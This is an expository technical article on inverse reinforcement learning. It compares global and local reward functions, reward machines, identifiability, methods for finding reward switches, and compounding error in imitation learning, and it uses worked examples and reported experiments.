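# Local and global reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

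## What is inferred when a reward is learned from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from the recorded behaviour of an expert, who may be a person, an animal or an already competent controller. A reward function gives a numerical score to what happens at each moment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two reasons for inferring the reward function instead: a machine might use it to acquire a skill, and a scientist might use it to find out what a natural system is optimising. Most methods return one reward function for the whole task, but others return several, each of which holds during only a part of it.

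The usual setting is a Markov decision process. Take a robot arm that has to pick up a cup from a table and then place it on a shelf. The state $s$ lists what matters at one moment: the pose of the arm, whether the gripper is open, where the cup is. The action $a$ is a motor command. A transition distribution $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the chance of each next state, so the cup may slip, and "Markov" means that these chances depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The reward function $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each state and action, say 1 for every step on which the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode lasts for $H$ steps, the horizon, and its return is

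$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; at $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Grasping the cup gives no reward here, but the optimal policy does it anyway because the reward on the shelf depends on it.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions (sometimes only video) of an expert doing the task. The analyst knows the states and actions, may or may not know the transition distribution, and looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations, but far too many rewards do. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so Arora and Doshi (2018) list it among the degenerate solutions in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying a reward by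 a positive constant does not change the optimal policy. Neither does potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ in some function $\Phi$ of the state. For a robot reaching for a cup, this could be roughly a bonus for moving the gripper towards the cup and a matching penalty for moving it away.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) treats differences in scale and shaping between rewards as ignorable. Rewards that disagree about states the expert never visited are a harder problem, since an expert who never drops a cup leaves no evidence about how bad dropping it would be. More data of the same kind will not help, because infinitely many rewards fit any number of demonstrations, as *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) stresses.

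### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

One way to choose among the candidate rewards starts by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a list of measurements (such as the distance from gripper to cup, or whether the cup is on the shelf) and $\theta$ is a list of weights. The expected return is then the dot product of $\theta$ and the expected discounted sum of the features. Any policy whose expected feature sums equal the expert's therefore earns the same expected return under the expert's weights, even if those weights are unknown. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that its algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

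Many policies can have the right feature sums. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced, picks the one with the most randomness in its actions, on the principle that an estimate should commit itself to nothing beyond what the data require. The measure of randomness is the causal entropy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)]$. Gleave and Toyer solve this constrained problem with one Lagrange multiplier per feature, and the multipliers turn out to play the part of the reward weights $\theta$. The solution is

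$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)\big),$$

$$Q_t(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big],\qquad V_t(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a).$$

Here $Q_t$ is the long-run value of an action and $V_t$ is a softened maximum over the actions. At the last step $Q_t$ is the reward, and one computes the rest backwards from there.

The soft-optimal policy picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their long-run value. If one of two actions has a long-run value higher by 1, the policy takes it about 73% of the time. Mistakes keep a positive probability, so the model can accommodate a human demonstrator who fumbles. The model also lets us reject a reward that is zero everywhere. Under that reward, if the same actions are open in every state, the soft-optimal policy acts uniformly at random, and a recording of someone deliberately reaching for a cup is evidence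 against that. Shaping is harder to rule out, because a shaped reward and the original lead to the same soft-optimal policy (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Fitting the weights means maximising the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_{\theta,t}(a_t\mid s_t)]$, where $\mathcal D$ stands for the demonstrations. For a linear reward its gradient is

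$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The algorithm solves for the soft-optimal policy under the current weights and runs it forward to measure how much of each feature it produces. It then raises the weights of features the expert produces more of, lowers the others, and repeats. The gradient depends on how the expert's and the policy's feature totals differ over the whole episode. Without discounting, ten steps with the gripper closed add the same amount to the total whether they come before or after the cup reaches the shelf, unless some feature records the difference.

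When each action has only one possible outcome and the starting state is fixed, the model simplifies so that the probability of a whole path is $\exp(G)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(G)$ over all feasible paths. Gleave and Toyer warn against using this formula in environments where outcomes are random. It can assign a high probability to a path that has a high return only by luck, and a policy based on it takes risks that the expert would not.

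### Matching the expert and copying the expert

Occupancy matching trains a policy to visit each state and take each action there as often as the expert does, which is a stricter goal than equal feature sums. The discounted occupancy of a policy is $d_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s,a_t=a)]$, and its expected return is $\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same return under every reward that does not change over time, linear or not. For imperfect matches, Lazzati and colleagues give a bound on the gap in return that can be used without knowing the reward and also covers rewards that vary from step to step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and no discounting, the gap is at most the summed absolute difference between the two visit distributions at each step, added up over the horizon.

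Adversarial imitation does the matching by training two networks against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon that Rawat and Rust review, a discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning with $\log D(s,a)$ as its reward. The best discriminator against a given policy is $d_E/(d_E+d_\pi)$, where $d_E$ is the expert's occupancy and $d_\pi$ is the policy's. The reward therefore changes with the policy, and once the match is perfect it equals $\log\tfrac12$ everywhere the expert goes. Training then ends with a good policy but a flat reward, which can't be used to train a second policy. Justin Fu and colleagues addressed this in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) by building the discriminator from $g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$,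 so that $h$ absorbs the shaping and $g$ can serve as a reward afterwards. Their proof that $g$ equals the expert's reward up to a constant assumes deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state.

Behaviour cloning infers no reward. It is supervised learning of the expert's actions. A network takes in a state, and training raises the probability of the action the expert took there. The objective is the same log-likelihood as in the maximum-entropy method, apart from discounting, but the maximum-entropy method considers only policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in a chosen class. This restriction lets it generalise from states in the demonstrations to states outside them. If the class is unlimited, the restriction rules out nothing, since, as Rawat and Rust observe, the reward $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$ fits any policy perfectly. A cloned policy has no inferred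 reward to guide it in unfamiliar states, and early mistakes can lead it there. This causes compounding error, the growth of total loss with the horizon.

### Global and local rewards

A global reward is a single reward function, fixed over time, that is meant to explain or train behavior across the whole task. A local reward applies only in one stage, segment or hidden goal. With $K$ local reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and a label $z_t$, the reward at step $t$ is $r_{z_t}(s_t,a_t)$. For the cup, $r_1$ might score how near the gripper is to the cup and $r_2$ how near the cup is to the shelf. A switch is a change in the label. "Local" has at least three meanings in this area, and evidence for local rewards in one sense is not evidence for them in the others.

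A reward can be local to a stage of the task or to a span of time. A stage is a part of the task with its own aim, such as grasping or placing. A segment is the part of one demonstration that belongs to a stage, and a subgoal is a state that ends the stage when it is reached, here the cup held firmly in the gripper. The stages typically come in the same order in every demonstration, so a clock or a measure of progress through the task may be enough to label them. The formal setting of Lazzati and colleagues lets the reward differ at each of the $H$ steps. A "single" reward of that sort could score grasping for the first forty steps and placing after that, which makes it effectively two local rewards. It would also give the wrong score to a slow demonstrator who is still grasping at step fifty.

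"Local" can instead mean local to a hidden intention, the variable that specifies which local reward the expert is following at a given step. Intentions need not come in a fixed order and may recur. A mouse in a maze might look for water, explore, and then go back to the water, and it may pass through the same corner with either aim. An observer sees only the movements and has to estimate the rewards, the switches between intentions and the probability of each intention together.

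In the remaining sense of "local", the expert has one overall reward, and only the fitting is local. The quantity $Z$ above is computed over all feasible paths, which is intractable for an arm with several continuously moving joints, so an analyst may approximate it using only paths close to the demonstrated ones. If this local fit beats a global one, the likely reason is that the calculation is easier, and the result is not evidence of how many rewards the expert has.

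### What a learned reward is for

The most familiar use of a learned reward is to train a policy. Arora and Doshi describe the best-known early case, in which researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features as a reward, then used reinforcement learning on it to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Lazzati and colleagues explain why not every reward for which the expert is optimal will do. Suppose the learned reward is 1 whenever the cup is above the level of the table. An expert who promptly lifts the cup and shelves it is optimal, but so is a robot that lifts it just as promptly and holds it in the air forever. Even a reward with the expert as its only optimal policy can fail, because in practice training finds a nearly optimal policy, which may do badly by the expert's real reward. The reward is adequate if every nearly optimal policy visits about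 the same states and actions as the expert, but this is a demanding condition.

A reward used only for prediction just has to give high probability to what the expert does next, and any of the many equivalent rewards will work. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of is roughly of this kind. A group working with Google Maps data estimated a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and the model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But a model that predicts well can still fail at the task. Arora and Doshi point out that two policies may differ in a single state and still have very different results, if that state is crucial. For example, a robot that agrees with the expert on 99 steps out of 100 will not lift a cup if the remaining step is closing its gripper. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the values of the two policies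 under the true reward instead, which is possible only where somebody knows the true reward, as in a simulation.

A learned reward may also have to transfer to a changed environment. The hope, which Arora and Doshi trace to Stuart Russell, is that a reward will still apply after changes that would ruin a policy. If the shelf is higher or the arm is heavier, the cup should still end up on the shelf. The reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ can fail to transfer. It predicts perfectly in the environment where the expert acted, but it has that environment's transitions built into it, so it can favor the wrong actions in a new one. Rawat and Rust cite a test by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant". When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, the ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while the reward from AIRL allowed an ant to develop a new crawling gait.

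Inferring the expert's goals is the most demanding use of a learned reward, because the reward itself is the finding. Shaping does no harm in training, but it can mislead this inference. A reward for bringing the gripper near the cup may only be the value of putting the cup on the shelf, moved earlier in time by a shaping term. A local reward for the grasping stage can therefore train an excellent policy without showing that the expert valued grasping for its own sake.

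## When does behaviour call for more than one reward, and can the rewards be recovered?

Observers usually start to doubt that a single reward explains an expert's behaviour when the expert acts differently in the same state. For example, suppose three cells lie in a row, with Home on the left, Middle in the centre and Water on the right. An expert starts in Middle, walks to Water, then returns through Middle to Home. An observer who records only the cell sees the expert leave Middle twice, first to the right and then to the left.

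A stationary policy, meaning one that does not change with time, cannot reproduce this walk reliably. If it steps right from Middle with probability $p$, it steps left with probability at most $1-p$, so it makes both choices in the expert's order with probability at most $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 1/4. In a discounted task with no fixed end, the soft-optimal policy of a fixed reward is stationary, so under any fixed reward the expert's walk has probability at most 1/4.

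Episodes of fixed length relax the restriction, since the soft-optimal policy may then depend on how many steps remain. Suppose that an episode lasts three steps without discounting, that the expert may also stay put, and that each step earns a fixed reward for the cell in which it ends. The expert's walk earns $r(\text{Water})+r(\text{Middle})+r(\text{Home})$. This total is at most three times the largest of the three rewards, which the expert could have earned from Middle by spending all three steps in the cell with that reward. The two totals are equal only when all three rewards are equal, and then every walk earns the same. So no fixed reward on cells makes the expert's walk strictly better than every alternative.

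A fixed reward on state-action pairs can still make the expert's walk optimal. Suppose the step from Water to Middle earns 2, the step from Middle to Home earns 1, and everything else earns 0. Of the 17 possible three-step walks, the expert's earns 3 and no other earns more than 2. At Middle with three steps left, the trip to Water is worth making, but with one step left, only the step to Home earns a reward. Multiplying both rewards by five makes the soft-optimal policy less random, so that it takes the expert's walk about 97% of the time.

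One fixed reward explains the behaviour, but it is odd because it is given for leaving the water, not for reaching it. It is also fragile, because in a five-step episode the best walk under this reward visits Water twice before ending at Home. Somebody who had been thirsty would presumably drink once, go home and stay there.

### Local rewards as memory in the state

The alternative is to add one bit to the state, "has drunk", which changes from no to yes when the expert enters Water and never changes back. Middle is now two states, one before drinking and one after, so a stationary policy can step right in the first and left in the second. A reward of 1 for being at Home after drinking, and 0 for everything else, makes the expert's walk the only optimal one over three steps. In longer episodes, the optimal policy under the same reward is to drink once, go home and stay there.

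One could also describe this expert with two local rewards, $r_1$ for reaching Water and $r_2$ for reaching Home, and a switch at the first drink. This is the same kind of description in a different notation. Let a rule $z'=f(z,s')$ update the label $z$ of the local reward in force. Then

$$\tilde r\big((s,z),a\big)=r_z(s,a)$$

is a single, fixed reward on the augmented state $(s,z)$. Conversely, a fixed reward on an augmented state splits into one local reward for each value of the memory.

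Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use a formal version of this idea. A reward machine is a small automaton whose nodes record progress through a task. Events such as "entered Water" move it from node to node, and each move gives a reward. The environment and the machine together form an ordinary Markov decision process, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a node. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on rewards that depend on the past, already gives an algorithm that constructs this augmented state automatically. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that standard reinforcement learning algorithms work again once the machine supplies the missing memory.

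The number of rewards an expert has therefore depends on how the state is defined. An observer who records the drink needs only one reward, while an observer who records only positions may need two. The equivalence concerns the rewards and not how the expert plans. An optimal policy for $\tilde r$ accounts for rewards after the switch. Given two ponds at the same distance, it would go to the one nearer Home, while an expert who thinks only about water until the first drink might go to either.

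### What a Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends on the latest state and action, and possibly the next state, but not on earlier history. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

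Their most instructive example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Two policies are acceptable: the first action in the first state and the second in the second, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, because whether an action is optimal in a Markov decision process does not depend on what the policy does in other states. Choosing the same action in both states is then optimal too, so the reward does not rule it out. For a similar reason, a reward cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the state is only a position.

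The corridor task is an ordering of trajectories that puts the expert's walk first. Over three steps, a Markov reward on states and actions can express this ordering, as the rewards of 2 and 1 show, but a Markov reward on cells alone cannot. Whether a Markov reward can express a task therefore depends on the reward's inputs as well as on the task.

Abel and colleagues also provide a polynomial-time test that either finds a Markov reward for a set of acceptable policies or shows that none exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A linear program then searches for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than all of these variants. Abel and colleagues ran the test on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with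 four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived examples, though a randomly drawn set of policies is hardly a typical human task. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible task. This is too strong, because if each state offers only one action, there is only one policy and any reward makes it optimal.

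An exact condition comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They begin with preferences over whole histories. If the preferences obey the four standard axioms of expected utility, each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and one can always define the reward of a new step as the change in utility that it brings. That reward may depend on everything that went before. For a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, which amounts to

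$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le 1,$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ placed in front of it. A first step can shrink the difference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse their order. An expert who ranks Home below Water when thirsty and above it after a drink violates the axiom, unless the drink is part of the state. The two-action example violates it as well, and Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel's group resolved that example by constructing a richer state.

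They give another example, in which an observer could miscount an expert's goals. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. It wants a high average total but is penalised for variance. If the penalty is large enough, its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. An observer with no record of the first amount sees an agent that sometimes prefers 1 and sometimes prefers 0, and might well infer two intentions, although the agent has a single aim throughout.

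### Too many rewards that vary over time

Letting the reward change at every step removes the problem of expressing the behaviour, but it creates the opposite problem. Solving the equations of the soft-optimal policy for the reward, and writing $\nu$ for the value function $V$, gives

$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

The expert's behaviour does not determine $\nu$. If we set $\nu$ to any number for each state and step, and to zero after the last step, the formula gives a reward under which $\pi$ is soft-optimal and $\nu$ is the value function. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) take this result from earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch and build on it in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*.

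In the corridor, the policy that follows the expert's walk 97% of the time can be described by a reward that changes at every step or by one that never changes. If $\nu$ is zero everywhere, the reward is just $\log\pi_t$, and stepping from Middle to Home has a reward of about −5.0 on the first step and −0.01 on the third. It looks as though the expert first dreaded going home and then stopped minding. If $\nu$ is instead the value function of the fixed reward that generated the policy, the formula gives a reward of 5 on both steps.

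Shehab and colleagues work with a grid of 25 cells, five actions and 50 steps. Knowing all 6,250 action probabilities exactly would still leave 1,250 values of $\nu$ to choose. Lazzati and colleagues list the usual remedies for such ambiguity as demonstrations from more environments or more experts, and human feedback. This extra information may not be available, and adding experts may help less than expected. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers fixed rewards under which each demonstrator is within a stated distance of optimal. The set of such rewards can only shrink as demonstrators are added, but it always includes constant rewards, which are as uninformative as a reward of zero.

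The remaining option is to make assumptions about the reward itself. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay try two: that the reward rarely changes, and that it is always a mixture of a few fixed patterns.

### Searching for the fewest switches

Under the first assumption, the task is to find a reward that fits the formula and for which $r_{t+1}$ differs from $r_t$ as seldom as possible. Problems of this type are hard in general, but a greedy search backward from the end solves this one exactly.

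1. Set the value after the last step to zero, and let the first interval end there.
2. For a candidate starting step $j$, check whether one fixed reward $r$ fits the whole interval. This means checking whether the equations $r(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$ have a solution for all states, actions and steps in the interval, with $r$ and the values $\nu_t$ as the unknowns.
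3. Find the earliest $j$ that works, by bisection: if the interval fits, try an earlier start, and otherwise a later one.
4. Record a switch at $j$ and keep the values found there. They become the end values of the next interval, which runs backward from $j$. Repeat until an interval reaches step 0.

All the equations are linear, so each check is fast. On the grid, some fixed reward always fits a one-step interval, because there are 125 equations and 150 unknowns. The full 50 steps have 6,250 equations and only 1,375 unknowns, so a fixed reward is unlikely to satisfy them all by accident.

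Why is it safe to be greedy? One might worry that a long final interval would commit the search to end values that make the earlier steps harder to fit, and so cost an extra switch later on. This cannot happen, because whether an interval fits does not depend on the values that follow it. Suppose that a fixed reward $r$ fits with some end value, and that a different choice of later rewards raises the end value by $\delta(s)$. Add $\delta(s)$ to every $\nu_t(s)$ in the interval and replace the reward by

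$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\delta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s')\big].$$

The equations hold again, and $r'$ is still the same at every step. The added term is potential-based shaping. (The printed proof by Shehab and colleagues adjusts the reward at one step only, after which it is no longer fixed. Spreading the adjustment over the interval repairs the proof and leaves the theorem intact.)

The argument also uses the fact that a reward that fits an interval fits every shorter interval inside it, because shortening the interval only removes equations. The greedy search places the last switch as early as possible, so no other solution can have an earlier last switch. By the same reasoning, applied interval by interval, each switch in another solution, counted from the end, comes no earlier than the corresponding greedy switch. If another solution had fewer switches, its first interval would start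 at step 0 and contain a stretch of time that the greedy search had already found no fixed reward could fit. This is a contradiction, so no solution has fewer switches than the greedy one.

The theorem guarantees that the algorithm finds the smallest number of switches, but not that it recovers their times or the rewards. If several placements achieve the minimum, the algorithm returns the earliest. A wrong reward in a late interval will not create or hide an earlier switch, but it changes the end values and so adds a shaping term to the reward of the interval before it.

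### How much data the search needs

Shehab and colleagues tested the search on a simulated expert on the grid whose reward switched five times, at random times. At each switch they added a random amount to every entry of the reward. The amount was between 0 and 0.1 at first and up to 0.4 in later intervals. They repeated this for ten reward functions. Given the expert's exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches at the right times. They then replaced the exact policy with estimates from recorded trajectories.

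| Trajectories | Switches found (mean; true number 5) | Agreement with the true intervals | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

Agreement here is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for random labels. The last column is a calculation from their error bound, and it goes a long way towards explaining the others. The method estimates $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ by counting actions separately for every cell and every step. With $n$ visits and confidence $\delta$, it allows each estimated log-probability to be wrong by

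$$\frac{\epsilon}{\hat\pi-\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{1-\delta}},$$

and accepts any reward that fits within this tolerance. The confidence in the experiment was 0.9999. The column assumes that visits spread evenly over the 25 cells and that the action has an estimated probability of 0.2. With 200,000 trajectories the tolerance is 0.14, which is larger than any entry of the smallest change in the reward, so a real switch can disappear inside it. The tolerance makes it easier for one reward to cover a long interval, and accordingly the algorithm never found more switches than there were. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay regard this as a merit, because the explanation becomes simpler when the data are weaker. For somebody who wants to know how many stages a task has, it is a bias towards too few.

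These are very large numbers for a world of 25 cells. By the same calculation, the tolerance for an action of probability 0.2 is infinite until each cell has about 124 visits at each step, which takes roughly 3,100 trajectories, so a few hundred demonstrations would be far too few. Lowering the confidence to 95% would reduce the requirement by a factor of only 2.7.

The experiment is a hard test in some respects, though. It allows the reward to be any list of 125 numbers, and the changes are small and have no pattern. A change from wanting water to wanting to go home would presumably be larger and easier to detect. An analyst who knows in advance which features matter also has far fewer numbers to estimate. Practical methods for finding hidden switches generally depend on such assumptions, and the table gives an idea of how much the methods must rely on them.

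### Rewards as mixtures of a few patterns

The second assumption lets the reward change at every step but requires it to be a weighted sum of a few feature functions, $r_t=U\alpha_t$. The columns of $U$ are the features, which the analyst does not know, and $\alpha_t$ holds their weights at time $t$. If the rewards for all the steps are the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is its rank. Minimising the rank directly is intractable, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute. An expert who alternates among $K$ local rewards satisfies this assumption with at most $K$ features. An expert whose interest shifts gradually from water to home also satisfies it, though counting switches would tell us little in that case.

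One experiment tested whether the resulting rewards transfer. The expert's true reward combined a feature for Home and a feature for Water, with weights that drifted at random over the 50 steps. Each method learned a reward on the open grid and then computed a policy for a grid with added walls and for one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. The scores are log-likelihoods of trajectories from the truly optimal policy, and values nearer zero are better.

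| Source of the policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, reused unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| One fixed reward (maximum entropy) | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |

The low-rank reward comes close to the true one in both grids. The fixed-reward method does worse than reusing the old policy, even though it received the true features. It probably falls short because it holds the reward constant while the expert's aims drift. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method with drifting weights, does even worse on the grid with walls, so allowing the reward to vary is evidently not enough by itself.

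The table provides no evidence for the fewest-switches algorithm, which this test did not include. The methods tested learned from the expert's exact policy rather than from demonstrations. The experimenters built the reward from two features with changing weights, so the low-rank assumption was guaranteed to be true and the assumption of a fixed reward was guaranteed to be false. The result shows that, with perfect data, a correct assumption about structure can yield a reward that transfers. We cannot infer from it how often human or animal rewards have that structure.

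### Are the fewest switches the true ones?

Shehab and colleagues prefer few switches, citing Occam's razor and the result being easier to interpret. Neither reason guarantees that the answer is true. Suppose the expert in the corridor had two local rewards, water first and home second. A recording of only that one walk also fits the fixed reward of 2 for leaving Water and 1 for stepping Home, so the fewest switches that fit is zero, although the true number is one. Data on what the expert does in other cells at other times could rule out the fixed reward, but an expert who always takes the same walk does not provide them.

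The search can also find too many changes of reward, because it places them at the same steps in every trajectory. Suppose a gust of wind sometimes delays the expert on the way to Water. At a given step, the expert in Middle has then already drunk in some episodes but not in others. The policy an observer estimates for Middle mixes the expert's behaviour before and after drinking, in proportions that vary from step to step. Explaining that mixture may take many changes of reward, although the expert changes aim only once in each episode.

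A memory that responds to events avoids the second error. In their work on reward machines, Shehab and colleagues compare what the expert does after each possible history of events. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must have left the machine in different nodes. In the corridor, the histories "Middle" and "Middle, Water, Middle" lead to opposite steps, so the machine must have at least two nodes. A logic solver then finds the smallest machine that assigns the two histories in every such pair to different nodes. In one test, the expert patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. The general guarantee requires histories of up to 256 events for this test, but histories of up to six events were enough to recover the true machine, apart from the names of its nodes.

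That test assumes the observer knows the expert's exact action probabilities after every history, and which room each cell belongs to. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, drop the second assumption and infer the rooms. On a 16-cell patrol task, this produced 414 million pairs of histories to keep apart, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Choosing informative histories to ask about reduced the number to 292,000. They still assume exact action probabilities, and they describe the method as a foundation, not yet a practical tool.

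Even with perfect knowledge of the behaviour, the smallest machine can be the wrong one. In another test by Shehab and colleagues, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then in a second, without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. The true machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for failure. In both of those nodes the reward is constant, so the robot has no reason to prefer any action and moves at random. The solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit the behaviour when it could use four nodes, and it still found one when it could use only three. That three-node machine does not distinguish success from failure.

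## How do noise and errors carry over from one stage to the next?

Even when a single reward can express a task with several stages, it may be hard to learn. In *Curricular Subgoals for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2023) attribute two problems to global rewards to motivate a method that trains towards one subgoal after another. The first is "redundant noise", in which each stage adds noise to the others while a learner explores them in order, and the global reward gives credit in the wrong places. In their example, a robot doesn't need to learn placing until it can pick. The second is "error propagation", in which a slight discrepancy early in the task leads to a severe error later.

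The diagnosis is plausible, but the paper offers little direct support for it. None of its experiments isolates either problem. For noise, Liu and colleagues cite one paper on anomaly detection and another on noisy observations, which differ from noise that comes from another stage. For error propagation, they cite a paper on exploration in inverse reinforcement learning and two by Stéphane Ross and colleagues, whose classic analysis is of behaviour cloning, which does not infer a reward.

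Errors could carry over from one stage to the next in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The first is compounding error, in which the policy's early mistakes lead it into unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes. The second is interference. If one reward function has to fit every stage, the data on grasping a cup can distort the reward for placing it. The third is poor coverage. A robot that usually drops the cup rarely gets to practise placing it, which leaves little data for improving either the policy or the reward in that stage.

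### Compounding error in numbers

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain compounding error with a short calculation. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and after its first error it loses every remaining step. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $H-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

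$$L(H)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)=H-\frac{(1-\epsilon)\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^H\big)}{\epsilon}.$$

When $\epsilon H$ is small, a policy with error chance $\epsilon$ at each step loses on average about $\epsilon H^2/2$ steps of an $H$-step task, so doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the loss. With an error chance of 0.001, the policy loses about 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and about 368 steps of a 1,000-step task. If the longer task consists of ten stages of 100 steps, the policy loses 4.9 steps in the first stage and 61 in the last. It is equally error-prone in both, but it has often gone off course before the last stage begins.

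If somebody puts the robot and the cup back where they should be at the start of every stage, each stage loses 4.9 steps and the whole task loses about 49. This reduction comes entirely from the reset. A policy trained on ten local rewards, with the same error chance and no reset, still loses 368 steps, because a local reward for placing does not return a dropped cup to the gripper. Better rewards alone would have to cut the error chance about tenfold, to 0.0001, to bring the loss down to 49 steps.

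The policy's ability to recover matters even more. If it has a 10% chance of getting back on course at each step after an error, it loses only about 10 steps in 1,000, and the loss grows in proportion to the task's length. A local reward could help by encouraging the robot to pick the cup up again. A global reward can do the same if the state includes the cup's position.

### What the horizon bounds assume

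The calculation takes the error chance as given, whereas Rajaraman and colleagues also relate it to the amount of data. Suppose there are $N$ demonstrations by a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Behaviour cloning then loses at most on the order of $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. At each step, the policy has roughly a $|\mathcal S|/N$ chance of reaching a state for which it has no demonstrated action, and the resulting losses build up as before.

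They also prove a matching lower bound. For any learner, there is some task on which it loses at least this much, up to a constant, even if it can act in the environment for $N$ episodes and ask the expert what to do in every state it visits. A learner within those limits therefore cannot avoid the bound by inferring one reward or several.

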